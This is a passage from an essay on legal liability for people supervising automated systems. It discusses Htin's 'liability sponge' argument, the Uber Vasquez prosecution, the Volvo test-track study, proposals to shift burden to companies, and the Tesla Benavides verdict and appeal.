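Htin argues that laws on human oversight often require vigilance that people can't sustain. When a machine rarely fails, its supervisor's attention fades, so the person is least ready to act when it does fail. If the law then treats the missed failure as a breach of duty, it in effect requires a task that nobody could perform reliably. The operator becomes a "liability sponge", much like the "moral crumple zone" that Douer and Meyer warn about. Chiodo and colleagues add that blaming the operator can protect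 a faulty system from scrutiny and keep it in use.

The Volvo test-track experiment supports the argument, since even watchful drivers sometimes failed to act. Htin's main example is Vasquez, whom the state prosecuted while Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family. Htin treats her distraction as a natural result of passive monitoring. That may explain why she was tempted to look at a phone, but streaming a television programme was still a choice. A supervisor who watches the road and fails to understand what they see has a much better excuse.

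Defenders of a strict duty reply that a weaker one would remove the incentive to pay attention. If drivers knew courts would excuse inattention as a human limitation, more of them might pick up their phones. Even imperfect attention is useful, since most of the watchful drivers in the Volvo experiment avoided the obstacle, and a driver looking at a phone would surely have done worse.

This reply justifies a duty to watch, which a person can choose to fulfil, but not a duty to succeed every time. The law can punish someone for picking up the phone and still accept that an attentive person may fail. It can also hold the company responsible for a job in which attentive people often fail. The threat of punishment does little to prevent lapses of attention that people don't notice.

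Htin's own proposal keeps negligence but moves much of the burden to companies. Organisations that use AI would have to design the human's job around what people can do, and train operators on how the system fails. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. But a company might complete all the required paperwork and still give its operators too little time to respond. The defence would be more convincing if it required the company to measure how many trained operators respond in time to realistic failures.

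Companies also respond to incentives, but the groups debating liability's effects in the Tesla appeal each have an interest in the answer. A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, according to Kang's *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (2026). Tesla warns that companies might abandon safety features because they fear being sued when drivers misuse them. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

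Dividing fault would hardly weaken a driver's incentive to watch the road when few drivers could pay even the reduced amount. In *Benavides*, McGee's 67% share corresponds to about $86 million of the compensation, compared with about $129 million if he had borne all the fault. Tesla, with the other 33%, faced a judgment of $243 million, and would have owed nothing if McGee had borne all the fault.
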